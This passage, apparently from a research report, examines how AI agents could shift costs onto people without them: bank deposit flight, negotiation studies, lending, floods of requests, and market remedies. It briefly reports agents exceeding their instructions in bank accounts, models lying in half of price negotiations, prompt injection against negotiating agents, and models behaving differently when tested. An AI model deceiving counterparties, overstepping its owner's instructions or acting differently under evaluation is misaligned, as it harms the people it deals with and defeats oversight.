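Axios reported in October that large American banks had found outside agents working in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

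The banks gave security as their main reason for the restrictions, and it is a good reason. But American lenders have also told regulators that agents could move idle deposits, so the restrictions protect the banks' cheap funding as well. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move clients' money automatically between current accounts and better-paying investments at its brokerage. JPMorgan would earn less on the money but keep the customer. A small bank without a brokerage does not have this option.

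A bank that blocks agents can still lose deposits to them. An agent that can only read a balance can tell its owner about a better rate and leave the owner just one button to press. An agent could also open an account at a rival bank, which would then collect the money through an ordinary bank transfer. The old bank would see a request from another bank, with no sign that an agent was involved.

### Rules for banks but not for their customers

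Most of the rules and guidance on AI in finance apply to financial firms. The OCC, which supervises America's national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) in November to tell its examiners how to assess banks' own use of AI, which the American government now calls "super intelligence". It covers payments but creates no new obligations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). In April, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on the risks of relying on models, but it left out generative and agentic AI because the technology was changing so quickly. Neither document covers a household or manufacturer that lets an agent manage its cash.

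An older American rule, on deposit brokers, comes closer. These firms place other people's money with banks, often wherever it earns most. Regulators consider this money likely to leave, so the rule limits when banks with weak capital can accept it. The rule gives regulators no direct power over the broker or the depositor.

An agent that moves savings to the best rate does a broker's job, but the law exempts anyone whose main purpose is something other than placing deposits. An assistant that also books flights and answers email is probably exempt. Even if it weren't, a weak bank could follow the rules on brokered deposits only if it knew which deposits had come through an agent. Banks can recognise some agents that log in with a password, but not those that use an approved link or a rival bank's transfer system.

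Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves any money, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026). Such checks would catch an agent that exceeded its instructions, but they would not stop a million agents from correctly following instructions to move deposits out of the same bank.

Albu reports that American regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials think the law may need to say how customers authorise an agent and who pays for its mistakes. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that AI developers should not receive immunity from liability. Liability for wrong payments would not cover a bank run, because a bank can fail even when every withdrawal is what the customer wanted.

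### What would slow a run

The economist Simon Johnson told a congressional subcommittee that once AI systems spot a weakness, deposits could leave within seconds, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. But US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households, and agents acting sensibly for them, have no reason to withdraw in a panic. Companies with large balances are the most likely to run, and agents could make some of them safer. For example, an agent could spread a company's $5 million across 20 banks so that insurance covered all of it.

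Insurance makes it easier for savers to leave for a better rate, since an insured customer can choose the highest rate without worrying about which bank offers it. A bank has more ways to respond to this kind of outflow. It can raise its own rate, as the online banks did, and agents that left for an extra percentage point might then return. The bank would survive with lower profits, and its borrowers might pay more.

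Daily transfer limits also slow withdrawals, though a large company's limit may be high. Rumours are harder to contain. When a group called Say No to Disinfo showed British bank customers false stories written with AI, a third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and another 27% "somewhat likely", Cyprus Mail reported. People often do less than they say they will in surveys, and an agent that checked the story before acting could be less likely than its owner to move the money. The language models that Anand and colleagues tested were less prone to runs than the Q-learning programs, though they behaved unpredictably.

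No regulator or researcher has documented a bank run driven by AI agents. The closest reports are of agents exceeding their instructions in a few customers' accounts, and none describes a loss of deposits large enough to threaten a bank.

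## Worse terms for people and firms dealing with an agent

A tenant negotiating rent or a supplier renegotiating a contract deals with a single counterparty, and can get worse terms even when no market falls. Researchers can study such dealings directly by having a person negotiate with an AI agent, so much of the evidence on bargaining concerns today's language models, though it comes mostly from experiments with small sums at stake. Evidence on automated lending and on large numbers of machine-written requests is older or less direct.

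### What an agent brings to a negotiation

Suppose a supplier would accept as little as £100 for a part and a buyer would pay as much as £140. Any price in between leaves both better off than making no deal. Negotiators call the £40 between the two limits the pie. A price of £120 splits it equally, and a price of £110 gives the buyer three-quarters.

Patience affects the split. In a well-known model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers and both lose a little by waiting. If the supplier loses a fraction r of the deal's value each week and the buyer loses a fraction q, and offers follow each other quickly, the supplier's share of the pie is

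q / (q + r).

A small supplier that needs the order to pay wages might lose 3% a week from delay, against 1% for the buyer. The supplier then gets a quarter of the gains from the deal, at a price of £110. An agent makes its owner more patient only if waiting was costly because it took up staff time. A buyer that urgently needs the parts is still in a hurry, even with an agent.

An agent can also hold many conversations at once. A buyer's employee might call three suppliers, while an agent could easily contact 19. If suppliers' lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between £80 and £120, the cheapest of three would accept £90 on average, and the cheapest of 19 would accept £82. Some of the saving is a real gain, because a cheaper producer does the work, and the rest is a transfer from suppliers to the buyer.

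Large companies started to automate supplier negotiations before today's language models existed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart uses software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not handle one by one. A 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by Walmart managers describes a trial with 89 suppliers. The software reached agreement with 64% of them, saved Walmart about 1.5% and got it more time to pay. Most of the suppliers who answered a survey liked the system. Small suppliers like these had usually signed standard terms, so some may have gained from being able to negotiate at all.

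### Trained negotiators against GPT-5

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of how people without an agent fare against one. It had business students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American university bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. In one exercise, the students were selling a property and negotiated only the price. Across 68 negotiations, the agent took 60.3% of the surplus from a deal.

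The students always played the seller, and no pairs of students negotiated the same sale for comparison, so some of the gap could reflect an advantage the exercise gave buyers. But most people who sell a property have never taken a negotiation course, so they might do worse than the students did.

The agent had no such advantage in a job negotiation that covered several issues. Across 40 negotiations, the students took 53.8% of the value being negotiated, a lead small enough to be due to chance. They had just received coaching on this type of negotiation, in which each side can give way on what matters less to it. Preparation may therefore protect people better when a negotiation covers more than price.

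Price bargaining also leaves more room for lies, because the other side usually cannot check a claim about a rival offer or a cost. Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other, and AI judges put Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate at 50% in price bargaining and 23% in negotiations over several issues. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share.

The advantage over people seems to be recent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared groups of people with groups of older models in a trading game, though people and models never played against each other. The GPT-4o groups did about as well as the people, and the Gemini 1.5 Pro groups did worse. Companies can now use stronger models than GPT-5, so the 60% figure may already understate what an agent can win.

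### When one side has a weaker agent

A person who keeps losing to agents could get one too, but a cheap agent may not close the gap. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle only with each other over real products, from electronic devices to houses. Compared with deals in which both sides used a strong model, buyers with a weak model paid 1–2% more and sellers with one received 7–14% less. The weak models were already old, so the differences between current products are probably smaller.

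*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) reports on more than 5,000 games between over 30 models. More capable models increased the total gains from a deal but also took more from weaker opponents, so whether the owner of a weak agent ends up better off depends on which effect is larger.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents of unequal strength trade people's real belongings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget and let Claude agents buy and sell for them for a week without asking for approval. It ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

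For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with the weaker agent did not notice. Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus scored 4.05 and deals made by Haiku scored 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. This is understandable because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't see that another agent would have got $65.

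The trial's evidence is limited because the employees were volunteers, the sums were small, and the only deals people carried out came from a market in which everyone had Opus. Nobody negotiated without an agent, so the trial can't show how such a person would have fared. But it suggests that complaints are a poor guide to whether people are getting bad terms.

### Writing the instructions

How well an agent performs also depends on the person instructing it, though researchers disagree about how much. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no reliable difference to prices. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) found the opposite in an experiment where people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold a used car. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the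 $4,000 difference.

The agents negotiated only with other agents, while a separate group of people negotiated over the same car themselves. Results varied at least as much among the agents as among the people. The personal characteristics of whoever wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about those characteristics. Switching to a better model made little difference.

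The two studies probably reached different results because people gave instructions differently. Anthropic's employees answered questions for less than ten minutes, and the company turned their answers into instructions. Imas and colleagues asked people to write a full strategy and let them test it as often as they liked. This left more room for differences in how well people instruct an agent, a skill the researchers call "machine fluency". People who lack it could adopt an agent and still get worse terms.

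Vaccaro and colleagues ran a larger contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used the same model, and the agents then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. Friendly agents reached agreement more often and, when there were several issues to settle, earned more overall. But forceful agents took a larger share of the deals they reached. In a further stage, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations against the agents, but the researchers were still collecting data when they reported their results.

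### Firms with thin records

Lenders often set terms without negotiating, by using software to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Suppose a lender pays 5% a year for its own money and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. If p is the chance of default, the lender breaks even at an interest rate i for which

(1 − p)(1 + i) = 1.05.

If 2% of exporters with long payment records default and 6% of those without records do, the first group pays 7.1% annual interest and the second pays 11.7%. A reliable exporter without a record pays the higher rate because the lender's software, though accurate about the group on average, cannot tell it from the others. On a $1 million loan for 90 days, this costs the exporter about $11,000 extra.

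The firm may then struggle to prove itself. Mukewar, in *Without the right data, AI could lock developing countries out*, describes a feedback loop in trade finance, the short-term lending that pays for goods in transit. Lenders train their models mostly on data from established routes such as China to the United States. The models treat missing data on newer routes as a sign of risk, so exporters there get less credit, complete fewer shipments and leave fewer records for the next model. A Vietnamese clothing maker whose foreign sales had grown fivefold in three years might impress an experienced loan officer, but a model might rate it as risky.

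Mukewar argues this but does not measure it, and runs a trade-finance company that would benefit if banks left these customers unserved. Mukewar says banks reject at least 40% of trade-finance applications from smaller firms in South-East Asia, and that the worldwide shortage of trade finance is $2.5 trillion. Neither figure measures the effect of AI. The Asian Development Bank had already put the shortage at $2.5 trillion in 2022, and banks turned away small exporters long before they used AI.

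There is better evidence that thin records lead to worse terms, although it concerns ordinary credit scores in the United States. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that these scores predict default less accurately for groups that lenders have historically neglected, mainly because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally accurate for all groups would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals between these groups and others. A better model trained on the same files would therefore help little.

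An agent might fill some of these gaps. It could ask an exporter for invoices and shipping documents, read them in Vietnamese and check them against customs records, at a fraction of what a loan officer would cost. Nobody has measured whether lenders' agents do this. The gaps could also widen if lenders in rich countries, which are further ahead with AI overall, stopped paying staff to look at unusual cases.

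### Requests that cost nothing to send

Claims, bids, complaints and job applications used to take effort, which limited how many each person sent. If an application takes an hour, people apply only for jobs they have some hope of getting. An agent can send hundreds, but the employer still has to read them. At five minutes each, 100 applications take about eight hours and 1,000 take 83. An employer that can spare eight hours will read about a tenth of the 1,000, so someone who wrote one careful application by hand now has about a one-in-ten chance of having it read.

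*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured part of this effect using hiring data from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before chatbots, employers would pay more for workers who had tailored their application to the job. Afterwards they would not, because a tailored application no longer showed much effort. In a simulation where employers learned nothing from written applications, the most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth won 14% more. The applicants in the data were mostly people using chatbots, so agents that apply on their own could have a larger effect.

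Another case comes from curl, a free program that moves data across the internet. Its developers used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, more than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, partly because people were sending reports written with AI. The developers stopped paying at the end of January 2026, which also ended the reward for people who found flaws by hand and had never sent a bad report.

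The same thing could happen to refunds and cancellations. Companies set prices on the assumption that most customers won't bother to use these rights. In Ifrim (2026), Shikko Nijland, head of the payments consultancy Innopay, gives the example of refundable air tickets. An agent could book several flights, watch the prices and cancel all but the cheapest. If many agents did this, airlines would charge more for refundable tickets, including to passengers who book one flight and take it.

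Suppose an online shop gets 1,000 orders, customers return 10% of them, and each return costs the shop £10. If a fifth of the orders instead come from customers whose agents order freely and return half of what they buy, returns rise from 100 to 180 and their cost rises from £1,000 to £1,800. Who pays the extra £800 depends on how the shop responds.

| Cost of returns per order | Customer without an agent | Customer with an agent |
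|---|---|---|
| Before agents, included in prices | £1.00 | – |
| With agents, included in prices | £1.80 | £1.80 |
| With agents, £10 fee for each return | £1.00 on average | £5.00 on average |

A fee for each return leaves customers without agents no worse off on average, though the few who do return something pay £10 at once. Higher prices make everyone pay for the agents' returns. A shorter deadline for returns could be worse still, because a busy person is more likely than an agent to miss it.

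Retailers have already tightened their return rules in response to human customers. Ifrim reports that two-thirds of American retailers introduced return fees within a year, and that some large ones cut the time allowed from 60 days to 30. Frequent returners are 5–8% of customers but account for 35–45% of returns. These figures show that companies will change the rules for everyone because of a small group, but not that agents have caused any of these changes.

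### When the person without an agent gains

People without agents can also benefit when others have them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. In one version, players could let an agent act for them on any turn, and the others could not see whether they had.

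Players who never used the agent to make an offer earned 21.6% more than people in an earlier experiment without AI, and slightly more than the players who did use it. The agents proposed larger trades than cautious people did, which created more value for whoever accepted. But the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the players who turned down the agent may already have been better bargainers. The result also depends on trades that can benefit both sides. When price is the only issue, as in the property sale with GPT-5, one side can gain only what the other loses.

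Non-adopters can also profit from an agent's mistakes. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, weaker buyer agents sometimes paid more than the list price, often after revealing their budget when the seller asked. Some weak seller agents accepted prices below cost. A person bargaining with such an agent could get a very good deal, but stronger models rarely made these mistakes, so companies that can afford them will offer fewer such deals.

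Someone who knows how agents work could use prompt injection, putting text in a message that the agent treats as an instruction from its owner. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this could be effective in their contest. Most people without agents would not know how to do it, and the other side might call it fraud.

Cheap agents may help households and small firms more than large companies, which could always afford professional negotiators. Comparing insurance policies, finding a builder and negotiating a lease often take more effort than the savings justify, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* expects agents to make such tasks worthwhile. Someone who values their time at £25 an hour won't spend three hours on calls to save £60, but could gain by paying £1 for an agent to make them. The benefit depends on whose agent it is,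 because one provided by a shop or website may put that company's interests ahead of the customer's.

When other customers use agents to compare prices, people who do not shop around could pay more, because companies would have more reason to offer low prices only to those who compare. British insurers did something similar without AI by charging new customers less and raising prices for loyal ones. The Financial Conduct Authority estimated that 6 million loyal customers overpaid by £1.2 billion in 2018.

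## Who could be made to bear the cost

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ended the loyalty penalty in home and motor insurance in January 2022 by banning insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. The regulator could identify both the seller and the overcharge. Most costs that agents impose are harder to assign, because each trade is lawful and the damage comes only from the trades combined. Exchanges, tax authorities, supervisors, slow institutions and exposed countries could each shift part of the cost, but not always onto the firms that use agents. Trials of these remedies have so far taken place in share markets, mostly ones with high-frequency traders, and none has involved AI agents.

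### Trading at set intervals

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges hold "frequent batch auctions", for example every tenth of a second, instead of handling orders one at a time. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive in each interval and match them at a single price.

In the earlier example of a snipe, the fastest buyer took a slow trader's 1,000 shares at $10.01 when they were worth $10.05, and gained $40. In an auction, five fast firms can all send orders before the interval ends, so arriving first gives no advantage. A firm that bids $10.02 loses to one that bids $10.03, and the firms keep outbidding each other until the price reaches about $10.05. The slow trader sells at that price and loses nothing.

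The slow trader would usually still have time to cancel. If it reacts a thousandth of a second later than the fast firms, it misses the deadline only when the news arrives in one particular thousandth of a second near the end of the interval, which happens one time in a hundred.

An AI agent might read an announcement 30 seconds faster than a person. The auctions would have to be 50 minutes apart to give the person the same chance of cancelling an order. But even a person who didn't cancel would get a fair price if several agents had read the news and bid against each other. If only one agent had read it, that agent would get the shares cheaply, as it would today.

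The largest trial of auctions came when the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had held them about every five seconds, switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared the shares of 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar South Korean ones, leaving out February to April 2020 to limit the effect of the pandemic. After the switch, market-makers' losses to better-informed traders rose by 36%. Their other costs and profits fell by 11%, perhaps because they could adjust their holdings at any moment. Overall, investors paid about 5% more to trade, though in less-traded shares the two effects cancelled out.

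Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. The firm is a market-maker with a stake in continuous trading. The paper compares Taiwan with Hong Kong over the full year before and after Taiwan's switch. The number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million. Price swings over two minutes shrank by 5.5% in Taiwan and grew by 12.5% in Hong Kong. Citadel Securities estimates that investors saved between 550 million and 1.4 billion Taiwan dollars a year.

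Both studies could be right about the number of shares on offer. Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer at the best price, and Citadel Securities found more at prices further away, which matter mainly to large orders. The academic study is more convincing on the cost of trading. Citadel Securities had no published spreads for the auction period, so it used two-minute price swings instead, and its comparison includes the worst weeks of the pandemic. Its lower estimate of the saving is less than a tenth of a basis point of the money traded, whereas the 5% increase is worth about half a basis point on each purchase or sale.

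Auctions can also be too far apart. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that Taiwan's market worked better as the exchange shortened the auction interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014. The best interval may therefore be shorter than five seconds, but no large exchange has replaced continuous trading with auctions a tenth of a second apart.

Auctions might also make crashes rarer and milder. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in a letter to the American futures regulator that auctions would lead traders to offer more at each price, making small flash crashes less likely. Jagannathan, an economist at Northwestern University, found that auctions a minute apart significantly reduce the severity of share-price crashes, but noted that exchanges have not adopted the idea.

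Exchanges earn more when people trade more, so they have a financial reason to resist replacing continuous trading with auctions. Volume in Taiwan rose after its switch to continuous trading, an increase that Indriawan and colleagues attribute to sniping. The American exchange company Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. Regulators would probably have to require a complete change.

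### Delays on incoming orders

An exchange can also briefly delay orders, a practice known as a speed bump. If it delayed every message equally, the fastest firm would still arrive first, so the delay has to apply to orders that accept a posted price but not to messages that cancel one. With a delay of three milliseconds (thousandths of a second), a market-maker that reacts two milliseconds after the fastest trader can still withdraw its quote in time.

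TSX Alpha, a Canadian stock exchange, introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in September 2015. Traders who posted prices could avoid the delay if they offered a minimum number of shares and paid a higher fee.

*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay mainly helped the fastest of these traders. A large investor often buys on several exchanges at once. Fast firms saw the purchases on other exchanges and cancelled their offers on Alpha before the investor's order got through the delay. They withdrew about two-thirds of the shares on offer there in this way, up from 15% before the change. Institutions' trading on Alpha halved, and spreads across all Canadian exchanges widened by about 0.2 cents a share, so an investor buying 100,000 shares would have paid roughly $100 more.

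Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, found no material change in costs across the market. They worked for Canada's securities regulator and central bank, and their data identified individual trading desks, so they could distinguish households' orders more reliably. They also found that the average trade was about 5% larger after Alpha introduced the delay. Large investors who often used Alpha paid slightly more per share but could complete their orders in fewer steps. Alpha changed its fees on the same day, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

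Neither study found a clear gain for slow investors. Alpha later replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond, according to TSX (2023). Delays this short would not help a person competing with an agent that reads the news in seconds.

### Charges on messages and trades

Economists' usual remedy for an external cost is a tax equal to the harm. Canada's share-trading regulator introduced something similar in April 2012, when it began charging firms for every message they sent, including cancellations, as well as for trades. Its aim was to recover the cost of its surveillance computers.

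*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) puts the charge at about 0.022 cents a message, so a market-maker that changed its prices a million times a day would have paid $220 a day. The number of messages still fell by about 30%, partly because firms did not know in advance how large their bills would be. Market-makers who update their prices less often are more likely to trade at outdated prices after news, so spreads widened by 9%. Households paid no more when they accepted a posted price, but did worse when they posted their own and waited for someone to accept it.

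In a later version of the study, the harm is larger. Spreads widened by 13%, and households that accepted posted prices paid 9% more. For institutions that did the same, the gap between the price when they decided to trade and the price they got grew by almost 29%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but in both versions the fee slowed the fastest firms and raised costs for other investors.

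Some large investors did gain from the fee. Korajczyk and Murphy studied it in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, using 1.2 million institutional orders. The fixed cost of an order rose by about three basis points, but the order's effect on the price fell by about 15%. The two changes balanced at an order size of about $2 million, so a pension fund selling $500,000 of one company's shares paid more, while one selling $10 million paid less.

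The fee was poorly aimed because market-makers send many messages for each trade, whereas a sniper needs only one order to take an outdated price. A better tax would charge market-makers less. Indriawan and colleagues note that Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3% and charges market-makers half that rate. But at 0.3%, a pension fund selling £50 million of shares would pay £150,000 in tax to avoid sniping costs of about £2,700.

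A tax on trading can also drive it abroad. Sweden taxed share trades from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. By 1990 more than half of Swedish share trading had moved to London, and the government abolished the tax the next year. Britain's 0.5% stamp duty has lasted because it applies to shares in British companies wherever the buyer lives. A government can therefore tax trading in its own country's shares and bonds more easily than it can tax fast firms. Such a tax would help a small country whose bonds foreign agents sell, but it would also fall on patient investors and might discourage them from lending.

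A charge may work better against floods of machine-written requests. Suppose the developers of curl, who stopped paying for reports of security flaws in 2026, had required a $20 deposit with each report and refunded it for every real flaw. Someone who sent 100 AI-written reports, of which five described real flaws, would have lost $1,900, while a person who reported one real flaw would have lost nothing. The developers would still have had to read every report, but they would have received far fewer.

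### When trading stops

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount. In May 2010, a five-second pause ended a fall in American stock futures, which suggests that a very short halt can bring buyers back.

China's experience shows the danger of a long trading halt. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day if the move reached 7%. The index hit both limits that day. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 13 minutes of the opening, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in a couple of minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

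The narrow gap between the two limits probably made matters worse, because after the pause, anyone who feared being unable to sell until the next day had a reason to sell at once. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that prices swing much more as they near such a limit. These advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, think circuit breakers may have to cover more markets and act more often if most traders use AI.

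When a market closes early, the losses fall on whoever has not yet sold. Suppose a hedge fund and a pension fund each want to sell shares worth £50 million at the previous day's price. The hedge fund's agent sells at an average of 3% below that price. By the time the pension fund's manager reads the news, the market has closed 7% down. If trading reopens at that level the next day, the pension fund gets £2 million less than the hedge fund did. If it needed the money to pay that day's pensions, it must also borrow. But if the fall was groundless, the closure stopped the manager from selling at the bottom.

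Trading halts also push selling into other markets. A lender can still demand cash while a market is closed, so a fund that cannot sell its Chinese shares may sell Thai bonds instead. Halts can also disrupt related markets, as the pause in sterling futures probably did in October 2016. No circuit breaker covers currency trading as a whole.

In June 2026 Breeden raised the possibility of limits or kill switches that would restrict trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. An authority could also switch off only the agents that use the faulty model, which would be more precise than closing the market but could remove more buying than selling. Suppose investors want to sell $1 billion of bonds and buy $800 million, and these agents account for $300 million of the sales and $500 million of the purchases. Without them, sales would be $700 million and purchases $300 million,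 so the gap would grow from $200 million to $400 million. The authority would need to know within minutes whether the agents were mostly buying or mostly selling.

A kill switch would at least put some of the cost on adopters. An agent stopped halfway through a plan might have bought a bond but not yet made the trade meant to offset the bond's risk, and the agent's owner would bear any loss.

### Rules for firms that use agents

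Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. Supervisors could instead test agents together before a crisis. A supervisor could give the same alarming news report to the agents of the 100 funds in the earlier example and add up their orders. If 60 of them each sold $10 million of bonds, the $600 million total would be three times what market-makers could absorb, a danger that testing a single fund's agent could not reveal.

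*How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) blog post, calls for stress tests that capture how AI systems interact and for better data on which firms follow similar strategies. To make adopters pay, a supervisor could require more capital from firms whose agents add most to the joint sale. Cecchetti and colleagues propose a narrower measure, requiring extra capital from banks that use AI or oversee it carelessly. Tests also have a weakness, because some models, as Breeden notes, behave differently when researchers are testing them.

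Supervisors could also limit how many firms rely on one supplier. If the same 100 funds were split evenly among five agents that decided independently, the standard deviation of their daily sales would fall from $300 million with one shared agent to $134 million. That is still more than four times the $30 million for 100 independent funds, and the figure could be higher because agents from different suppliers may share data and goals. A limit could also prevent some firms from using the safest model. Adrian more modestly suggests that authorities avoid rules that steer firms towards a short list of approved suppliers.

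Financial supervisors have little power over AI providers. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that these companies are not financial institutions and that most are based outside the EU. They suggest a "skin-in-the-game" requirement, under which providers would have a stake in the results of what they sell, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to put their own money into their funds. Firms that use AI would have to show that they understand the risks.

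The effect would depend on whose losses the provider shared. A provider that shared its client's trading losses would try to prevent blunders, but it would also want the agent to sell before everyone else, which harms slower investors. To protect non-adopters, the provider would have to share losses outside the client firm, which are much harder to measure. Cecchetti and colleagues add that a loss-sharing requirement would need very clear legal responsibility for harm done by AI. They also warn that insurers might accumulate too many of these risks.

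Legal responsibility for harm caused by AI agents is still unclear. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a chain in which one company develops a model, others adapt it, a bank or fund uses it, and the result affects someone outside the chain. Regulators usually hold the user responsible, assuming it can foresee and control the risks. With an agent, the user may not know about flaws that arose earlier in the chain. Legal responsibility often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, so the person harmed could be left without compensation. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the user primarily responsible and giving developers and intermediaries a share that reflects what they knew and could have prevented.

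Liability works best for one-to-one dealings. According to research that Reed and colleagues cite, a United Nations model law on automated contracts generally holds users to the deals their systems make, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. Under such a rule, a tenant could enforce a good deal that a landlord's AI agent had offered, but might lose it if they had tricked the agent. Liability would do little about losses caused by the combined selling of many funds. If 100 funds each lawfully sold $10 million of bonds, a pension fund that lost money would have nobody to sue.

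Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest labels that show customers when a product relies on AI, including when a market-maker uses it extensively. A label would not change the price, but it could prompt a customer to ask for another offer.

### What slow institutions can do for themselves

A pension fund can avoid forced sales by keeping more cash. If it sells £50 million of bonds a month and holds one extra month's worth in cash, which earns one percentage point less, it loses £500,000 a year in income. A forced sale at a price 5% too low costs £2.5 million, so the cash pays for itself if it prevents one such sale every five years. Holding three months' worth would cost three times as much, and the extra two months would help only in longer slumps.

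The fund can also trade in the end-of-day auction that most stock exchanges hold, where nobody can exploit an outdated price. A large order can still move the auction price, and a fund that sells on the same date every month is easy to predict. Households can add a minimum price to their stop-loss orders, which would have prevented sales at a penny in May 2010, though the order might then not go through. An importer can pay more for a currency option that can't be cancelled by the price at midnight.

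Investment funds can make savers who withdraw pay the cost of their withdrawals. Suppose savers withdraw £10 million from a £100 million fund, and selling enough bonds to pay them costs 2%, or £200,000. Ordinarily, the savers who stay bear most of that cost. Under a method called swing pricing, the fund lowers the price it pays that day, so those who leave get £9.8 million. This reduces the advantage of having an agent that withdraws first. Funds can also block withdrawals for a time, but savers who expect a block have a reason to leave before it starts, as with China's circuit breaker.

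Daily limits on customers' transfers would give a bank more time to borrow or to sell bonds at a reasonable price. But companies need their money on time to pay staff, so a low limit might drive away the customers the bank most wants to keep. Supervisors could instead make banks hold more cash. The main international rule typically assumes that households withdraw 3–10% of their deposits in a month of stress, and Cecchetti and colleagues report that regulators are considering a stricter version because customers can now move money online. Banks would earn less on the extra cash and might pass the cost on to borrowers.

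Slow institutions could also adopt agents. In the model of runs described earlier, investors who try to leave succeed only half the time, and those who fail lose 2. An agent that always gets out would save its owner 1 on average during a run. But each investor who adopts an agent also makes runs more likely, which harms the other investors, including those who still have no agent.

This depends on what the agent does. An agent that only warned its owner, or bought bonds after a groundless fall in their price, would not add to a run. A pension fund could choose a different model from the one most hedge funds use and tell it never to sell because of a single news report. The fund might not need an agent for ordinary trades if its market-makers used them, just as New York's slow investors paid less once market-makers could buy faster price data.

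### What countries can do

Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency so that they can buy their own currency when investors sell it. If a country borrows dollars at 7% and keeps $10 billion of reserves in American government bonds at 4%, its taxpayers in effect pay $300 million a year to insure themselves against decisions that foreign funds make.

Reserves help most when selling lasts for days or weeks. The rand's fall in January 2016 took about ten minutes in the middle of the night, so a central bank would have needed staff on duty or a program that bought rand automatically. From December 2014, Mexico's central bank offered $200 million on any day when the peso had fallen by at least 1.5%. It dropped this rule in February 2016 and began selling dollars without warning. Agents could quickly learn a published rule and trade ahead of it. Surprise purchases of a currency are harder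 to exploit but require a quick decision.

A central bank can also borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve through a swap line, in exchange for its own currency. The Federal Reserve decides who gets one, and South Africa and Turkey did not get one in March 2020. Since then, central banks without a swap line have been able to temporarily exchange American government bonds for dollars, but this helps only countries that own enough of those bonds.

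Some countries have taxed foreign investors on entry. Brazil introduced a 2% tax on foreign purchases of its bonds in 2009 and raised it to 6% in 2010. For a fund that stays ten years, 6% is about 0.6% a year, while a fund that leaves after a month loses far more than it could earn in interest. The tax therefore falls mainly on investors who are likely to leave quickly. Brazil removed it in June 2013, during the taper tantrum, because it needed foreign money. Such a tax raises the cost of borrowing, and it has to be in place before a crisis, when a government has least reason to turn lenders away.

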